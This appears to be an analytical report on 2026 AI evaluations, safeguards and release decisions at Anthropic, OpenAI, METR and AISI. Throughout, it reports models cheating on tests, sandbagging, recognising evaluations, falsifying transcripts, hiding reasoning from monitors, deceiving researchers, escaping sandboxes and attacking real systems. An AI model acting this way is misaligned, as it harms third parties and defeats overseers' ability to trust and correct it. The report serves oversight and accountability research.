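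Cheating is broader than looking up answers. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

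| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated have problems. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

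METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. Counting the cheating runs multiplied the estimate by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from about 1.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for ruling out such a high level of ability, but METR had not produced the scores itself, and a trend is least useful when a model departs from it. METR's time horizon could not have supported the stronger claim in OpenAI's system card, published 13 days later, that the model also fell short of the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

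### Recognising a test and holding back

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat, which it did in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a very obvious trap.

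A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or incorrect objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The line that peralice added may have had such a large effect because it mentioned agent behaviour, which also hinted at the objective.

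All six models did worse in the safety tests than in real use, which means these tests can make a model look less safe than it is. So evaluators can't correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested by assuming that this always makes it look safer than it is.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an AI judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how far to adjust the audit's conclusions.

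These studies concern how models choose to behave. A model that recognises a test threatens a capability rule-out only if it then deliberately underperforms. It would be easier for a model to do this without also misbehaving in alignment tests if it knew which kind of test it was taking. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, summarises a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart.

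The main check for deliberate underperformance is to read the model's reasoning, as METR did with help from AI when it tested GPT-5. This works only if the reasoning is candid and the record of the run is accurate. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from the July incident and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was minor. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, so the investigators could work out what they were doing.

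Some of these agents also sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and a number of them crashed or ended their runs as a result. The agents weren't trying to hide an ability, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. But an evaluator who saw only the failed runs would have misjudged why they failed.

Developers can accidentally make models' reasoning less reliable. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports discovering that a fraction of its training runs had rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

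For similar reasons, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI could detect it, OpenAI would probably notice more serious misalignment too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That warning is sensible, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret without evidence about how the developer trained the model and whether the developer's monitoring would have caught misconduct.

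### When a test becomes too easy

Evaluators can rule out a dangerous capability only with a test that the model fails. If the model passes, they know only that its ability is at least as high as the test requires. A saturated test therefore gives them no upper limit on the model's ability, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

METR encountered this with Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that for long tasks METR more often had to guess how long people would take, which made even those few data points less reliable.

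One response is to build harder tasks, as METR has done, but this gets more expensive as models improve. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

The tasks might not stay hard for long. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November, the best public model would have an even chance of completing a 32-hour task within a month. In six months its time horizon would be about 86 hours, and a set of 50 tasks that long would take 8,600 hours of specialists' time.

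Evaluators can also rely more on expert judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. A test like this covers skills that an automatic score misses, but it reflects one organisation's work and standards.

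METR had even less evidence when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. METR (2026) based its view of the model's progress primarily on one optimisation task, a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. It was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A year earlier, METR had called this very unlikely even for an improved successor to GPT-5. The more cautious wording is appropriate because METR had less evidence and the model was much stronger. METR later had far more internal information for its wider assessment of Anthropic.

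METR has also begun to measure directly how models affect researchers. A pilot listed among its notes randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Such a trial can still be informative after a model passes a fixed test, but it takes people's time and covers only one task.

If a developer can't support the claim that a model lacks a capability, its remaining option is to treat the model as if it had the capability. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cyber. A developer that does this doesn't have to rule out the capability at that threshold, but it still has to show that the model is below the next one, which requires tests that are harder to build.

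### When tests reached real systems

Good elicitation can make testing dangerous. Evaluators remove safeguards and provide tools to see what a model can do. If containment fails, a capable model can then act on real systems without its usual restrictions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that this had happened in their cyber tests.

OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet, except for an internal service that let them install software (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They wrongly believed the scorer would reject flags obtained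 by cheating, so most of the attack could not have improved their results.

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. One of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how significant the board was.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, although the models were told in the prompt that there was no access.

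The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the malicious software package it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The tests differed, so the results are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

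Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had that chance of going wrong, a batch of 1,000 would have only a 4% chance of including one that did. The real risk was uneven, since four of the six runs came from the same test, but a developer could easily have done 1,000 runs without seeing the problem.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the runs described earlier. Its *Incident Report* gives several causes of the incident. Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. Faulty prompts don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

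Impossible tasks contributed to OpenAI's incident too. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Impossible tasks are bad for measurement as well as safety, because a model will fail them whatever its ability.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because an open internet connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising that it was real.

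Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle.
- State what is in and out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim about the environment.
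- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

AISI is making similar changes and now requires staff to justify internet access. By the time iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* appeared, AISI had also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its isolation, so that a single compromised component should no longer give a model access to the internet. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

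Some of these changes also make results easier to interpret, especially the check that every task is solvable. Others make elicitation harder. A model without internet access may fail at an attack it could complete with it, and detailed scope instructions may give it clues about what the evaluators are measuring. Anthropic still allows internet access for some tests if it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. When evaluators can't meet that condition, they have to account for the missing access before using a failure to rule out a capability.

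## Deciding what to do with a model

After the tests, someone at the company has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Capability tests inform the first decision, while the second depends on how well the safeguards resist attack and whether they cover everyone who can use the model.

### Who decides

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required staff to write a capability report arguing that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't argue that, they had to write a second report showing that stronger safeguards met the required standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to show their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither had to approve it.

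Anthropic now puts this reasoning in its Risk Reports and has given the trust more power over them. Since April 2026, it has also had to brief the trust regularly. As of August, the trust had not used its power to request an external review.

OpenAI's leaders decide what to do with a model after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says an internal Safeguards Report informed both the recommendation and the decision. The public system card only summarises the report, because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

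In both arrangements, the chief executive has a large say in the final decision and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's 2025 policy at least gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a say as well. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but its directors would need to know the evidence well enough to disagree.

Outsiders rarely learn how much people inside a company disagreed. One exception was in August 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes according to The Next Web, revealed that senior people had argued for and against raising the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported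 "very low".

The review also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not delay the report to address them in more detail. A model is a poor judge of a report on its own safety, but this one could read far more of the company's records than most outside reviewers can. Without the published review, readers would not have known that the rating was contested.

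### Acting on an unclear result

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that had crossed a weapons threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for the second reason, and said it had not determined whether the model needed them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was unsure whether the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could, so it wanted to "bias towards caution".

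Adding safeguards can be sensible even when a model has probably not crossed the threshold. Suppose testers think there is a one in five chance that it has, and that the safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. The safeguards are then worth having if they cost less than a fifth of the harm expected from an unprotected model that has crossed the threshold. When the possible harm is a mass-casualty attack, even a much smaller chance can justify considerable expense.

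The burden was manageable because Anthropic had started early. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them because it expected near-future models to come closer to the threshold. If the safeguards had not been ready, the same unclear result would have forced Anthropic to choose between delaying Opus 4 and relying on interim measures.

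The new safeguards against misuse were narrow, with the classifiers described earlier blocking only a small class of dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop people from getting help with a long sequence of steps, and especially from using universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to retrain the classifiers on synthetic versions of them.

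Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorise access, and another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need to move an unusual amount of data, and security staff would have time to notice and block the transfer.

Anthropic then had to show that these protections met its own standard. It published a redacted version of its argument, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which outsiders could examine. The company acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

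A developer can act on an unclear result for a long time if it can sustain its safeguards. Anthropic was still doing this with Mythos 5.1, more than a year later.

### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

OpenAI had less time to prepare when it reached a similar conclusion about Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

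OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

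On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. If its monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on the benchmark results and working exploits described earlier. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

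### Two different reasons for pausing

OpenAI was also responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It paused several kinds of work that summer, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks.

| Work that OpenAI paused | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited route for running code, then reviewed each workload |
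| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Higher safety and security standards, which OpenAI linked to both the incident and Astra's capabilities | The largest resumed on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Evidence that Astra might be Critical | From 7 August until each workload complied |

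The restrictions of 7 August are evidence that a capability threshold can stop training, because they followed directly from the test results. The two-week training pause is not, because OpenAI's account of 1 September dates it to the aftermath of the incident and says its purpose was to make the training systems more secure. Fortune (2026) could suggest otherwise, since it reported the two-week pause alongside the framework's commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold, and quoted OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

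Even those restrictions were not a complete halt, which the framework requires only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed its stricter controls in the same notice as the warning, stopped the work that did not meet them, and continued the rest. If publishing the list counted as specifying the safeguards, OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise is much weaker than it sounds because the halt can end on the day it begins.

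The incident also exposed a limit of the framework, because a policy that concentrates on what a company must do before release can miss harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI believes, from retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI planned to revise the framework, and OpenAI says the new version will combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

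### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra, and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

The evidence on safeguards against misuse was fairly strong. Without help from classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming companies and let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and added defences against them.

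To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and tempted them to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour behind the July incident, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour it had not yet seen. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

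OpenAI's backup is to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions, but Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every case but caught Astra in fewer than 11%. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor without telling Astra to evade it, Astra did not hide its reasoning.

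OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to covertly underperform. This weakens the case that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, since both conclusions assume that the model did its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI is less able to monitor Astra, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade detection.

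The external monitoring has gaps too. It runs alongside Astra's work and can pause or end a conversation, but a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. It also can't automatically stop some requests that developers send through OpenAI's API, because it can't link them into a single conversation.

OpenAI reduced the remaining cyber risk by restricting access. Fortune (2026) reported before the launch that only a handful of partners would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

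That makes OpenAI's vetting of users an important safeguard. Someone who took over a Daybreak Blue account would get far more help than an ordinary user, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. OpenAI still blocks many requests from these users. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber requests.

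OpenAI tied its decision on Astra closely to evaluation results. It had published the threshold beforehand, reported that the model met it, and explained what safeguards followed. But the framework doesn't specify how many jailbreaks or unauthorised actions are acceptable, so OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, made its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

### When thresholds did not decide the outcome

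Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted or withheld models for reasons that their capability thresholds don't cover.

| Model | Decision | Stated reason | Connection to test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | Tests prompted the decision, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
| Model 2 | Internal use only | An exploratory model never meant for release | None stated |
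| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | Alignment tests prompted the decision, with no capability threshold involved |

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web reports that the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, which supports Anthropic's main reason for caution. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws in practice.

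Anthropic's August Risk Report described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz suggests that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Anthropic's explanation doesn't support any one of these over the others, so its decision not to release Model 2 can't count as an example of a company withholding a model because of a test result.

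Keeping Model 2 inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it unless someone steals it or gains access to it. It does much less to prevent sabotage and automated AI research, because those threats arise from internal use. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, but Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. For Astra, by contrast, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely.

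Anthropic said it did not need to follow OpenAI in pausing training because its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a strong claim to make so soon after the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed on 28 September that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected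 the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which made a tendency to exceed its instructions more serious.

Test results therefore seem to have directly affected this decision, but the tests measured what the model tended to do, and OpenAI's capability thresholds don't limit how often a model may deceive people. The decision shows that a company can give up a planned release over poor alignment results, but outsiders can't use the published thresholds to check whether it would do so again.

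Mowshowitz has come to expect developers to change a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous without crossing a threshold, Mowshowitz expects them to act as though it had crossed one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

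### Eleven months without the classifiers

A developer can reach the right conclusion about a model and still fail to apply the safeguards that follow from it. Anthropic introduced classifiers for Claude Opus 4, for example, but according to The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report, they blocked nothing from their first deployment in May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models.

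About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's weapons threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

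The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking answers and turned off their logging. No alerts reached reviewers, and Anthropic could find out what had happened only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything that people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

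| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning makes sense if an attacker needs help over many steps.

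The review was least thorough for red-teamers' conversations, where a malicious request would have been hardest to spot because red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged, finding nothing concerning in them would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 concerning ones among the rest. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous conversations. It gives reasonable grounds for thinking that widespread misuse did not occur, but it can't rule out a single careful attacker.

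A separate failure on the same platforms affected Mythos Preview. In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the biological classifiers blocking its answers. During those two weeks, Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations was not fully in effect. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

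Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifier gap was still open. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it rated the risk from its models as "very low". In August, after discovering that it had been wrong about which users its safeguards covered, Anthropic raised the estimate to "low", although the capability tests had not changed. It said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it did not know about.

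## Checking the developer's conclusions from outside

METR, an outside reviewer, examined only the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its review could not have exposed the classifier gap. To interpret a reviewer's agreement, readers need to know which claims the reviewer examined, how the reviewer judged them, and how much say the company had over what the reviewer published.

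### What METR checked

In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, the reviewers made three separate judgements about Anthropic's main claims:

- **Adequacy of information:** Did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigour:** Does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic appropriately confident in it?
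- **Agreement:** Does METR think that strong evidence supports the claim, whether it comes from Anthropic or from elsewhere?

For the first two, METR rated each claim "sufficient", "significant issue" or "critical issue". A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's key conclusion. A critical issue is serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

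| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

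METR accepted the first and third claims but was unsure of the reasoning connecting them. Anthropic had studied AI research and treated it as an early proxy for other fields, without arguing that AI would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought it probably would but wanted to see the argument. Anthropic had also overlooked acceleration short of full automation. METR's example was AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose only the overall direction.

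### The survey of 16 staff

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

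An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand. So even if all 16 had chosen that answer, it would not have shown that they thought the chance was very low.

At first, five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

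METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. Even without pressure, following up with only these five could bias the result, because some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, and a follow-up might have raised their estimates.

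METR found other problems with the survey. Its title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a specific safety level, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, because the developers in its own productivity trial had been wrong about whether AI made them faster.

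METR recommended wording the survey neutrally, asking more people, and either adding an answer option such as "less than 1%" or letting respondents give their own percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence, including results on a capabilities index, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still insufficient.

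METR was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. That public record is good evidence about the model, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of releases. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April and published on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A review this slow can improve the company's next argument but comes too late to affect the release it examines.

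METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to specify that the assumed software improvements were "modest". It therefore published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report with the expected corrections. METR advised readers to use the original version, which preserves a record of the error. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate without making the survey stronger evidence.

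### A doubling that Anthropic did not report

METR had much better access by the time it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both findings can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

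The disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

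The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but it matters under Anthropic's policy. The company's two remaining promises to delay and its automatic requirement for an external review of some reports apply only to models past the research threshold. Anthropic's own interpretation of an estimate close to that threshold therefore helped determine whether the company had to follow these stricter rules.

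### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

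METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
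| The same index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons why the last estimate is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

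METR's access to unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone using only public releases could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

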